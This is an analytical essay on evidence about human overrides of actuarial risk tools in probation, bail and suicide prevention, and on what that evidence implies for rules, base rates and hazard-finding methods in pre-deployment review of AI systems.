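*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use in structured risk* (2025) covers 21 studies of overrides on eight tools. In studies that analysed the overridden cases separately, the AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the overrides removed nearly half of the tools' ability to rank these people.

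The largest study in this area, on American federal probation, shows how that can happen. Probation officers score each person they supervise on 15 factors. The total puts the person in one of four risk categories, from low to high, which guides how closely officers supervise them. An officer can change the category with a supervisor's approval. Some overrides follow a policy for particular groups, mainly people convicted of sex offences. The others are discretionary, and the officer must justify them in writing.

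In *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020), Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues examined 259,571 people under this system. Officers overrode 10.6% of the scores, and about 99% of those overrides raised the assessed risk. Yet police rearrested 15.0% of the people whose scores were overridden within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study.

Those two percentages don't prove that the officers were wrong, because the overridden people had lower scores to begin with and were likely to have fewer rearrests anyway. It is more informative to compare them with people in the same score category whom officers did not override. An earlier study of 58,524 federal assessments, which Cohen and colleagues summarise, made that comparison and found similar rearrest rates, so the people officers chose to override were about as risky as their scores indicated.

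The table shows what the overrides did to the categories. Both columns cover the same 27,480 overridden people.

| Risk category | Rearrest rate, sorted by original score | Rearrest rate, sorted by category after the override |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% of 12,766 people | 9.7% of 175 people |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% of 9,452 | 7.5% of 5,503 |
| Moderate | 27.9% of 5,229 | 16.9% of 4,801 |
| High | 18.2% of 33 | 16.9% of 17,001 |

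Apart from the 33 people in the top category, the original scores separated safer people from riskier ones quite well. After the overrides, the "moderate" and "high" groups had the same rearrest rate, and the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

Much of the loss in predictive accuracy came from the policy on sex offences, under which officers moved 93% of the people concerned into the highest category. This left little basis for ranking them by risk, and the AUC for this group fell to 0.51. These overrides are weak evidence about professional judgment because the officers were applying a blanket rule that predicted rearrest badly. The discretionary overrides are better evidence, and they also reduced the AUC, though by less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

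The officers' written reasons help explain this. In a quarter of the discretionary overrides, the officer cited substance abuse, which the score already includes. More than half of all the reasons given were already covered by the score, so the officers were counting the same facts twice. Officers also cited electronic monitoring or the collection of fines, which make a case more work without making the person more dangerous.

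Closer supervision may have prevented some of the crimes the officers expected, which would make good overrides look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate is 15.0% however one sorts the people. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because both columns describe what happened after the closer supervision. Assigning the extra supervision at random could show whether the overrides were mistaken or the supervision prevented crimes.

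Excessive caution can't be the whole problem either. In a Canadian study of 3,646 people described by Cohen and colleagues, most of the 237 overrides lowered the risk level, yet predictions for those 237 people still got worse. But a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, where overrides affected only 7% of cases, found a drop in accuracy too small to distinguish from chance.

### Broken legs

Meehl's classic case for overriding a formula is a professor who usually sees a film on Fridays but will miss this one because he has broken his leg. The override makes sense because a broken leg is too rare for the formula to have learned from it, anyone can check whether the leg is broken, and the injury affects cinema-going strongly enough to outweigh everything else about his habits. Most hunches lack these features. When an officer raises someone's risk level because of drug abuse, that fact is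 relevant, but the score already includes it and its effect is far from certain.

The last feature is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose a rule gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a reviewer reverses ten of them. If the reviewer picks the ten at random, about two will be wrong. Reversing all ten corrects those two and spoils the other eight, so the total of correct verdicts falls from 80 to 74. To break even, the reviewer must pick ten verdicts of which five are wrong, which is two and a half times as many as chance would give. Breaking even is harder when the rule is better. If the rule is right 95% of the time, the reviewer must find errors at ten times the rate of chance.

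This is why a reviewer with real insight into the rule's errors can still do harm by overriding it. In the first example, a reviewer who found those errors at twice the rate of chance would still correct four verdicts and spoil six.

### Bail judges who beat the algorithm

A few people do improve on an algorithm's recommendations by overriding them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm estimates whether each defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judge can override the recommendation in either direction.

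A strict judge will see less misconduct because more defendants are in jail, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

But the judge had jailed some of those low-scoring defendants, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. The answer depends on that estimate, though several other ways of estimating the outcomes gave similar results.

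At the same release rates, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The successful judges seem to have stood out by using facts that the algorithm didn't have. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also resembled the other judges in years on the bench, demographics and political affiliation, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

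To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group of judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The successful judges did better than the algorithm's version of their decisions, so the other information they considered must have helped. The remaining judges did worse than the algorithm's version, and for them the extra information mostly added noise.

A survey of the judges suggests that the useful information concerned defendants' mental health, substance abuse and what they could afford. The successful judges gave these factors more importance when deciding whether to require money for bail, while the others gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the less successful judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. They became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing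 a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail. The researchers call this evidence about the judges' reasoning suggestive, and it is weaker than the evidence that the two groups performed differently.

A court could not have identified the good judges by seniority, and probably not by confidence either. It would need records of each judge's overrides and how those overrides turned out, much like the log Meehl proposed for clinicians.

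### Why summary ratings hold up better than overrides

Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured. A summary rating usually agrees with the sum of the factors, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Chevalier's samples. An AUC for summary ratings therefore covers many easy cases in which the assessor and the list agree, and some of the accuracy attributed to judgment comes from the list. The drop from 0.674 to 0.593 covers only cases in which someone departed from the rule. The loss would be much smaller across a whole caseload, because nine-tenths of cases keep their original scores.

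But this can't explain everything. When two people had the same total and assessors rated one higher, that person was more likely to be violent. The people the federal officers moved up were no more likely to be rearrested than others in the same category.

The order of work may explain some of the difference. A clinician using the HCR-20 considers all 20 factors before reaching a verdict, and so counts past drug use once, giving it whatever weight seems right for the patient. A probation officer starts with a score that already includes drug use. If the case still seems worrying, the officer is likely to rely on the most obvious facts, which the score probably includes too.

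The selection of cases also matters. The clinician judges everyone and can adjust in either direction, while the officer acts only when a case stands out, often because the offence is frightening. Frightening offences are not always the best predictors of another arrest. Other research cited by Cohen and colleagues found that many people under federal supervision for sex offences had lower rearrest rates than the supervised population as a whole.

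Working conditions also differed, since most of the summary ratings came from research projects, while the officers were doing their jobs. In the American samples, summary ratings had an AUC of 0.59, lower than the 0.63 for the federal officers' discretionary overrides. The people and outcomes were different, so this gap doesn't show that overriding is the better method. Summary ratings "hold up" only in the sense that they match the sum of the same list, and that sum may be a poor predictor. A clean comparison would give the same cases to similar staff and have half of them write summary ratings while the other half override a score.

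### When a miss is much worse than a false alarm

AUC treats misses and false alarms alike. If a harmless person ranks above a dangerous one, AUC falls by the same amount whether the danger is shoplifting or murder. Ogonah and colleagues note that the right balance between misses and false alarms depends on how severe the outcome is and what the assessment leads to. An officer who overrides only to raise a risk rating may therefore be reasonable in accepting more false alarms to avoid misses, even if the ranking gets worse.

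Whether it is reasonable depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the person will cause harm, e the chance that closer supervision would prevent it, L the cost of the harm and C the cost of the supervision. Moving the person up is worthwhile when

p × e × L > C

If p is 7% and supervision always works, the harm has to be at least 14 times as bad as the supervision to justify it. If supervision works one time in five, the harm has to be about 71 times as bad. A burglary may not be that much worse than supervision, but it is easy to accept that a killing is.

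However, this is an argument for caution, and an agency can also be cautious by lowering the cutoff for everyone. The federal officers moved up 12,766 people with low scores, and police later rearrested about 900 of them. If the agency had instead moved up the same number of people from the low/moderate category, then at the 18.7% rate in the table, the group would have included about 2,400 people whom police later rearrested. The extra supervision would have cost roughly the same and reached more than twice as many people who were later rearrested.

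The federal study counted any arrest for a new offence, including misdemeanours, but the officers could answer that they were worried about particular crimes. The study can't show whether their overrides directed attention to the few people who would do something terrible. A smaller Canadian study of young offenders, which Cohen and colleagues also describe, measured sexual reoffending separately. Assessors had raised the risk level of 74% of the youths with sexual offences and lowered none. The overrides also made the predictions of sexual reoffending less accurate.

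## Does the evidence carry over to AI deployment?

Some of the evidence carries over. The studies so far concerned prisoners, patients and defendants, but people who review AI systems may also weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, so a consistent procedure should help there too. An actuarial rule is harder to carry over because it requires records of past cases. A company could collect enough records for frequent, small updates, but could hardly do so for the rare release of a much more capable model.

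### What an actuarial rule needs

Researchers on American federal probation could draw on more than 250,000 similar people, and police records showed which of them went on to another arrest. An AI company that wanted a comparable rule would need four things:

| | Frequent small updates | Rare frontier releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Many comparable cases** | Perhaps, at a large company | A few a year at most |
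| **Outcomes that someone observes and records** | Yes for quick, common harms, less so for slow ones | Not for the worst harms |
| **Stable conditions** | For some months | No, since each release may bring new abilities |
| **Known predictors of harm** | Some, from earlier complaints and incidents | Mostly theories |

Microsoft's nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in a year would be enough to fit a formula if the products were similar, but a tool that summarises meetings and one that answers health questions fail in different ways. Updates to a single chatbot are more alike, but there are far fewer of them. Dawes (1979) wrote in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that a fitted formula needs 15 or 20 cases per factor, so a rule with ten factors would need at least 150 updates. At OpenAI's pace of about five major updates a year, collecting that many would take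 30 years, although a company that also recorded its minor changes could get there sooner.

In one respect, outcomes are easier to record for software than for parole. A company can give an update to a random 1% of its users and compare them with everyone else, but a parole board can't try out a prisoner's release on a small scale. If the companion chatbot's new version doubled the number of people who talk to it past midnight, the company could know within weeks. It would not see whether those people had stopped calling their friends, and it might release several more updates before anyone found out.

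The most important outcomes of a frontier release are those nobody wants to observe. Suppose a company has released 12 models and nobody has used any of them to build a weapon. A formula fitted to those 12 cases would put the risk of the next one at zero. But even if all the releases were alike and each carried a 22% risk, there would still be about a 5% chance of all 12 being harmless. So 12 harmless releases don't rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable, and the next model will probably be more capable.

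Changing conditions can also make a forensic tool's high-risk flags less reliable. The developers of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide built it on Canadian prisoners and psychiatric patients, 31% of whom were violent again. Weber, Schnyder and colleagues (2025), in *The key role of base rates*, found much lower recent reconviction rates for violent offenders, 13% in Austria and 21% in Germany. They calculated that even if the tool still told violent and non-violent people apart equally well, the share of its high-risk flags that were correct would fall from 48% in the original group to 23% at the Austrian rate and 35% at the German rate.

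Weber and colleagues therefore recommend reading a score mainly as a rank, such as "higher than 90% of offenders", and treating the predicted rates with caution. An AI company could likewise look more closely at the highest-scoring tenth of its updates without knowing how many of them would do harm.

### Rules that need no outcome data

A company without outcome records can still write a consistent rule. Dawes showed that a formula may beat experts even if nobody has fitted its weights to past cases. The simplest version gives every factor the same weight:

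score = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ, where z = (value − average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the average. Dividing by it puts all the factors on one scale, so that factors measured in minutes and percentages can be meaningfully added. Before adding them, the team reverses any factor for which a high value means less harm.

Here is how that might work for two updates to the companion chatbot, with invented numbers:

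| | Average of past updates | Standard deviation | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodbyes at which the chatbot urges the user to stay | 2% | 1 point | 3.5% (z = +1.5) | 2% (z = 0) |
| False statements by the user that it accepts | 10% | 4 points | 6% (z = −1) | 18% (z = +2) |
| Average daily use | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes (z = 0) | 35 minutes (z = +0.5) |
| **Score** | | | **+0.5** | **+2.5** |

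Update B looks riskier. It would still look riskier if the team doubled the weight of any one of the three factors, so debating the exact weights would not have changed the result. Comparisons like this often hold up when the weights change, but not always. Dawes gives the example of two unrelated factors, X and Y, where the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80.

The method did well against both people and fitted formulas. The figures are correlations between the predictions and what happened:

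| Prediction | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged by other Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

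Fitted weights did best only in the largest group, which had enough cases to estimate them well. The 0.19 in the last row is unreliable because the admissions committee's opinions were usable for only 23 of the 111 students, but the pattern doesn't depend on that row.

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing and recording the right facts but bad at combining them. In Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did.

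This is the best reply to the objection that AI companies lack the data for a rule. A review team would need to know only which factors matter and whether each one raises or lowers the risk of harm, so it could write a rule without a record of past harm.

### Do reviewers know which way the factors point?

The directions matter much more than the weights. Dawes derives the correlation between an equal-weight score and the outcome:

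R = m × r ÷ √(m + m(m − 1) × c)

Here m is the number of factors, r is their average correlation with harm, and c is their average correlation with one another. With three factors, r = 0.3 and c = 0.2, the score's correlation with harm is 0.44, which is better than any of the factors alone. If the team gets the direction of one factor wrong, the correlation falls to 0.19. If it gets two wrong, the correlation is −0.19, so the updates with the worst scores tend to be the least harmful.

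For a familiar product, reviewers can correctly judge whether most signs count for or against it. Pressing users to stay when they say goodbye is surely a bad sign. Long conversations are harder to interpret, since they could reflect growing dependence or help a widower get through a bad month. Frequent refusals could mean that a chatbot is careful or that it turns away people in a crisis.

Dawes's condition is also strict, because each factor must affect the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the others. A better memory may be harmless in a dry office assistant but make a warm companion much harder to leave. An equal-weight score would add the same amount for memory in both.

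With a new kind of system, reviewers may be guessing whether each factor counts for or against deployment, and their list may omit the factor that matters most. Equal weights make the treatment of listed factors consistent, but an unlisted hazard has no effect on the result. The case for such a rule is therefore good for a chatbot that has already been through many updates, but weak for the first model with a new capability.

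### When harmful launches are rare

As harm gets rarer, a smaller share of a review's flags are correct, and a better screen may not help much. Suppose that 20 launches in 1,000 are harmful, and that a screen flags 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the others:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| **Cleared** | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

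Only 14% of the flags are correct. Catching all 20 harmful launches would raise that only to 17%. For half of the flags to be correct, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to about 1.6%.

The company could instead send the 114 flagged launches to a second review. If the second reviewers had the same error rates and made their mistakes independently of the first, they would flag about 13 harmful launches and 10 harmless ones. More than half of the launches flagged twice would be harmful, but the company would approve seven harmful launches instead of four. In practice the second reviewers would probably read the same test results as the first, so they would repeat some of their mistakes.

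The 2% is invented, but some forensic base rates are that low. Weber and colleagues pooled seven samples on the Static-99R, which predicts sexual reoffending. It flagged 46% of the people who reoffended and 14% of those who didn't. At a base rate of 2%, which they found in German statistics on sexual abuse over three years, about 6% of its flags would be correct. At 13%, the rate in a high-risk Australian group with mental disorders, 33% would be. These estimates are rough because there were so few samples.

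At the German rate, the tool's low-risk ratings would be correct 98.7% of the time, compared with 98% if it simply rated everyone low-risk.

### Suicide prevention without risk scores

In a 2022 clinical guideline, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) responded to this problem by advising clinicians not to use scales or low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. It also advised against using them to decide who gets treatment. In 2025 NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extended this advice to all mental health practitioners in England.

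Clinicians should instead ask open questions, such as "What is on your mind at the moment about suicide?" Together, the clinician and patient work out what the present difficulty is, what makes it worse and what keeps the patient safe, and then write a plan. Every clinician still covers the same headings, but no longer assigns a score or category.

The accuracy data justify their wariness. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms caught 45% to 82% of cases, with false alarm rates of 5% to 9%, comparable to the imaginary launch screen, but only 6% to 17% of their flags were correct.

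As with the Static-99R, the result depends heavily on the base rate. Spittal and colleagues imagined an algorithm whose flag multiplies the odds of harm by ten. If it predicted suicide in the general population, 0.1% of its flags would be right. The figure would be 17% for suicide in the year after a hospital stay for self-harm, and 66% for another episode of self-harm in that year. The last figure is fairly high, so the case against prediction is much stronger for suicide than for repeated self-harm.

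Some of the simpler scales do worse than clinicians. *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items in the prediction of repetition* (Taylor, Steeg and colleagues, 2020) covers 483 hospital visits for self-harm, 145 of which were followed by another within six months. Clinicians' ratings of the chance of repetition, on a scale from 1 to 10, had an AUC of 0.74, and the patients' own ratings had an AUC of 0.71. A new scale of five equally weighted items had an AUC of 0.56.

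This is weaker evidence against Dawes than it seems, because the scale flagged anyone with at least one of the five items and so treated a patient with one item like a patient with all five. Ranking patients by their totals might have worked better. The items were also poor predictors. The best one, earlier psychiatric treatment, had an AUC of 0.65, and a search through the scales' items found no combination that beat it. Clinicians and patients presumably knew things that the forms did not record.

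Other arguments for the guidance are weaker. NHS England points out that 80% of the people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated as low or no risk at their last contact. But that could happen even with a useful rating. If 9,700 of 10,000 patients were rated low, and 16 of 20 suicides were in that group, the other 300 patients would still be about eight times as likely to die by suicide. The figure is a good reason not to withdraw care from people with low ratings, but it doesn't show that the ratings contain no information.

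A *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) makes a plainer mistake when it says that tools with a predictive value below 5% are wrong more than 95% of the time. That error rate applies only to the cases they flag. In the launch example, 86% of the flags are wrong, but 90% of all verdicts are right.

The official evidence was also limited. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included only two studies, both comparing ratings by different kinds of staff. Neither tested whether patients fare better with a risk assessment than without one. The committee relied mainly on its own experience, including its concern that hospitals used low scores to refuse care.

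In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) object that NICE left out a large body of research on how well the tools predict. They agree that denial of care is a real danger, but nobody has shown that it happens more often with tools than without them. They also criticise NHS England for extending the advice to other patients without a new review. Even so, they don't want hospitals to adopt the tools until trials have tested the effect on patients.

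Both sides have a stake. Fazel helped develop competing suicide risk tools. Keith Hawton and Nav Kapur, whose research underlies the NHS guidance, co-wrote the studies by Taylor's and Spittal's teams.

The idea that carries over best to AI is protecting everyone instead of trying to find the few dangerous cases. A hospital can make a safety plan with every patient who has self-harmed, and a company can monitor every launch and keep a way to withdraw it, whatever its score. But a clinician can make a safety plan without predicting anything, while AI reviewers still have to decide whether to release a system. Without the score, they would have to rely on unaided judgment, which did worse than the tools at predicting crime.

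### When is a rule worth writing?

Cost is another reason to treat small updates and frontier releases differently. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained the economics in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what the law allows. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves that decision to whoever judges the case later. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply, because someone has to work out what they mean in each case.

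Suppose a company needs 400 hours to develop and test a rule about dependence on chatbots, and two hours to apply it to each update. A standard such as "do not release if users are likely to become harmfully dependent" takes 20 hours to write and 40 hours of discussion per update. The rule takes 380 more hours at the start but saves 38 hours on each update, so the totals are equal after ten updates. Over 100 updates, the rule takes 600 hours in total and the standard takes 4,020. For two frontier releases, the rule takes 404 hours and the standard takes 100.

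The rule must stay current for ten updates to make up for what went into writing it. If the product changes so much that the company has to rewrite the rule every six updates, the rule never reaches that point.

Kaplow also separates when a rule is written from how complex it is. A company can write a one-line rule or a forty-page one, but a very simple rule will block some harmless launches and allow some harmful ones. Staff hours are in any case a small part of the cost of a frontier release. A company might reasonably spend 400 hours on a limit it will use twice if it expects its executives to be under pressure to release the model once it is finished.

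### How much harm is acceptable?

Even a perfectly measured risk doesn't settle whether to release. In the launch example, 14% of the flagged launches are harmful, so blocking one is worthwhile if the harm would be more than about seven times as bad as losing the launch. About 0.45% of the cleared launches are harmful, so the company should not release those either if the harm would be more than about 220 times as bad as losing the launch.

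A company that puts the ratio at 5 would therefore release everything, one that puts it at 50 would follow the screen, and one that puts it at 500 would release nothing. All three could agree about the screen's accuracy. They disagree about how bad the harm is, how valuable the product is and perhaps whose interests count, and more data on past launches would not resolve that disagreement.

Dawes describes a case in which people separated the two questions. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the bullets caused worse injuries. Each side brought ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets.

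Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers named three concerns: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on how much each concern should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the one in use and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

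Testers at an AI company could likewise estimate how many users an update would harm, and someone accountable for the decision could set the limit. But unlike the equal weights used to predict students' grades, those in Denver were a compromise between people who wanted different things, and no outcome could show that they were correct.

The equal weights were not quite neutral either. The ratings for serious injury and for danger to bystanders were almost identical, so equal weighting in effect counted one property of the bullet twice. Similarly, an equally weighted review list with three items on emotional dependence and one on dangerous medical advice would give dependence three times the weight, even if no one had decided that it matters three times as much.

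## Which kind of review finds hazards nobody listed?

Reviewers find more problems when they are looking for a specific kind and have a method for finding it. A general checklist often works no better than giving reviewers no guidance, though a checklist written for the specific case can match the best alternatives. Most of the evidence comes from software inspection and auditing, and it is less consistent than the evidence on prediction.

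The prediction studies tested a different skill from finding unlisted hazards. A parole board already knows it has to predict whether a man will reoffend, but the reviewers of an AI system have to think of the question first. Suppose a married couple share a tablet that runs the companion chatbot's new version. The wife tells the chatbot that she is looking for a flat because she wants to leave her husband. The next evening he picks up the tablet, and the chatbot asks how the flat-hunting is going. Once someone has described this case, anyone can see the danger and reviewers could estimate how often it would happen, but it is hard to think of beforehand.

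The survey in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) separates identifying a hazard from judging how likely it is. Some participants read only about a use of generative AI and must work out for themselves what could go wrong before they judge its likelihood. Others read a version of the scenario that already contains a failure. Nearly all research on risk assessment resembles the second version.

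### Looking for faults in a specification

Software engineers have run some of the most direct experiments on how well reviewers notice faults, because they can count the faults in a document beforehand and then see how many a reviewer finds. In 1995 Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili published an experiment of this kind with 48 graduate students in 16 teams of three. Porter and Votta repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies and reported the results in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

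The teams inspected two specifications, documents that set out what a program must do. One was for a car's cruise control and had 26 known faults. The other was for a system that monitors water levels and had 42. The researchers had not planted any of these faults. Each reviewer spent up to two hours alone with a document, and then the team met to agree on a list of faults.

Some teams reviewed ad hoc, with each member given a general description of the possible faults and free to look for them in any way. Others used a checklist with questions such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" The rest used directed scenario review, in which each reviewer follows a specific procedure to look for one class of fault. In these teams, one member looked for inconsistent descriptions of data, another for functions that would do the wrong thing, and the third for functions that were missing or ambiguous.

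Here is the average share of the known faults that the teams found:

| | Ad hoc | Checklist | Directed scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water levels | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water levels | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenarios did best and the checklist did worst in every row. The gap between the checklist and ad hoc review was small enough to be due to chance among the students but not among the professionals, so the checklist seems to have made the professionals slightly worse at finding hazards.

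Each figure for the professionals comes from only two inspections. Teams that began with scenarios had to keep using them in the second round, because the researchers feared that these teams would carry the procedures over into the other methods. Some of the scenarios' advantage could therefore come from stronger teams happening to start with them. The professionals' low scores are less worrying than they look, because the specifications used a formal notation and the students were taking a course in formal methods.

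### Why divide the work?

Porter and Votta's explanation is that three people with the same general instructions look in the same places and leave the same gaps. Dividing the work helps even if nobody becomes more observant overall. If three reviewers work independently and have chances p₁, p₂ and p₃ of noticing a hazard, then

chance that the team misses it = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

Three generalists who each have a 30% chance of noticing a given hazard would together find about 66% of hazards. Suppose instead that each reviewer takes responsibility for one class of hazard, and notices 70% of the hazards in that class but only 10% of the others. For any hazard in one of the three classes, the three reviewers' chances still add up to 90%, but the team finds 76% of such hazards.

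A team of specialists is likely to miss hazards that fall outside every member's specialty. If three reviewers each had a 10% chance of noticing such a hazard, the team would find only 27% of them. If half of all hazards were of this kind, the specialists would find about 51% overall, fewer than the generalists.

Reviewers with a scenario were no worse than the others at finding faults outside it, even though Porter and Votta estimated that the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist did. Perhaps working through a procedure helped them understand the whole document better. An AI company can't count on the same result from a reviewer who spends two hours on weapons and then has to notice a problem with shared tablets.

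The team meetings produced no net gain in faults found. The professionals noticed another 5.0% of the known faults during the meetings but left out 6.7% that someone had already found. For the students, the figures were 3.9% and 7.2%. Reviewers may have forgotten a fault or let colleagues talk them out of it. A deployment review that records only what the meeting agreed on could lose hazards in the same way.

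### Do the results hold up?

Other researchers got mixed results. Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*, mention two experiments with students in which directed scenarios did not help reviewers find more faults. The researchers who ran them pointed out that the students knew little about the subject and had too much to learn at once. That may be right, but the same would be true of a new member of a review team. A meta-analysis of five experiments favoured scenarios overall, although its estimate of how much they help was very imprecise. In another experiment, ad hoc reviewers did better than those who followed procedures built around a program's inputs and outputs.

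Laitenberger and colleagues tested a related method called perspective-based reading. Each reviewer examines a design and carries out set tasks from the point of view of one person who will work with it. Among 18 practitioners, teams using this method found 58% of the faults, 41% more than the checklist teams, and spent less time per fault.

But in *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues found no such advantage among 59 students in Osaka. Individuals found 70% of the planted faults with a checklist and 69% with perspectives. When the researchers combined individual findings into three-person teams that existed only on paper, the checklist teams did better.

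Their checklist was much more concrete than Porter and Votta's. The researchers had written it to avoid the known weaknesses of checklists, and its 20 questions came with a description of where in the design to search, so it already resembled a procedure. Some of the disagreement between these experiments may therefore come from different uses of the word "checklist." Both "Is user data protected?" and "Open the login diagram and follow the password through each step" could appear on a checklist, but only the second gives the reviewer a specific action to take.

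*What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) pooled the experiments on the method and found no clear benefit. On requirements documents, teams using it did better than teams with no set method but worse than teams using checklists. The paper also found strong signs of researcher bias, so the most favorable results deserve some suspicion, as with the risk assessment tools that did better in their designers' own studies.

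The type of fault also matters. *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems* compares three methods for inspecting code, and a tailored checklist was the most effective overall. However, when related functions were scattered across the system, reviewers seemed to do better with a method that required them to work out from the code what each part was meant to do. The shared tablet is a similarly scattered problem. The memory, the friendly greeting and the couple's shared login each work, so someone who checks them separately will find nothing wrong.

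### Telling reviewers what to worry about

Naming the class of danger may be enough to help reviewers find hazards nobody listed. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two security faults. The code wrote users' emails and passwords into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

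| Instructions | Found the leak into the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Review it for security problems (41 people) | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item security checklist (35 people) | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this code (41 people) | 46% | 68% |

Asking people to look for security problems had a very large effect, but adding a checklist made no significant difference, even though both checklists included items that pointed to the planted faults.

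The reviewers' explanations suggest why. Only one of the 33 people without security instructions found the leak into the log, and that person worked at a bank that warns its staff about such leaks. Several others said they had been thinking about things like the structure of the code, and one had assumed somebody else would assess security separately. Braz and colleagues also describe research in which 40 students wrote programs to store passwords. None of the 20 with ordinary instructions stored them securely, while 12 of the 20 whose instructions mentioned security did so to some degree.

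This is encouraging for anyone who writes review questions, because adding a sentence takes little effort. But the researchers had already picked the right class of danger. Someone at the AI company would have to think of "people who share a device" before a reviewer could look for it. The experiment also can't show whether the instruction made reviewers miss other kinds of problems, because the researchers had tried to remove every problem from the code except the two security faults.

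### Fraud checklists and irrelevant facts

Auditors have a harder version of the task, since a dishonest company hides what they are looking for. In an experiment published in 1989, Karen Pincus gave some auditors a questionnaire about possible signs of fraud. The questionnaire made no significant difference when the company was honest, but when the company was fraudulent, auditors who had it rated the risk of fraud lower than those who didn't. In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) gave 69 auditors a case from a real prosecution by the US financial regulator, and again the auditors with a standard risk checklist gave weaker assessments.

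Pincus suspected that auditors without the questionnaire concentrated on the bad signs, while those with it considered a more balanced set. The auditors with the questionnaire may also have considered fewer relevant facts, because they stopped at the ones on the form.

Wood tested another explanation in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*. Dilution happens when irrelevant facts weaken the effect of relevant ones. An auditor with a list of warning signs may compare the company with an imaginary fraudulent company and treat any difference as reassuring. For example, learning that the company has cut one of its 11 holidays might make fraud seem less likely, though it shouldn't.

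Wood gave 140 auditors a case about a textbook publisher. In one version a single family dominated the board and managers' pay depended on aggressive sales targets, while the other version had neither problem. Some auditors also received six irrelevant facts, including the lost holiday and a fall in property taxes. They rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 to 9:

| | Relevant facts only | With irrelevant facts |
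|---|---|---|
| **High-risk company**, with questionnaire | 7.00 | 6.50 |
| **High-risk company**, without questionnaire | 6.07 | 6.60 |
| **Low-risk company**, with questionnaire | 5.58 | 4.82 |
| **Low-risk company**, without questionnaire | 5.61 | 5.37 |

The irrelevant facts lowered ratings by an average of 0.63 among auditors with the questionnaire. The other auditors' ratings hardly changed, rising by 0.15. Wood concluded that the questionnaire impairs judgment. The evidence is not strong, since each group had only 15 to 20 people and the difference was just large enough to pass a one-sided statistical test.

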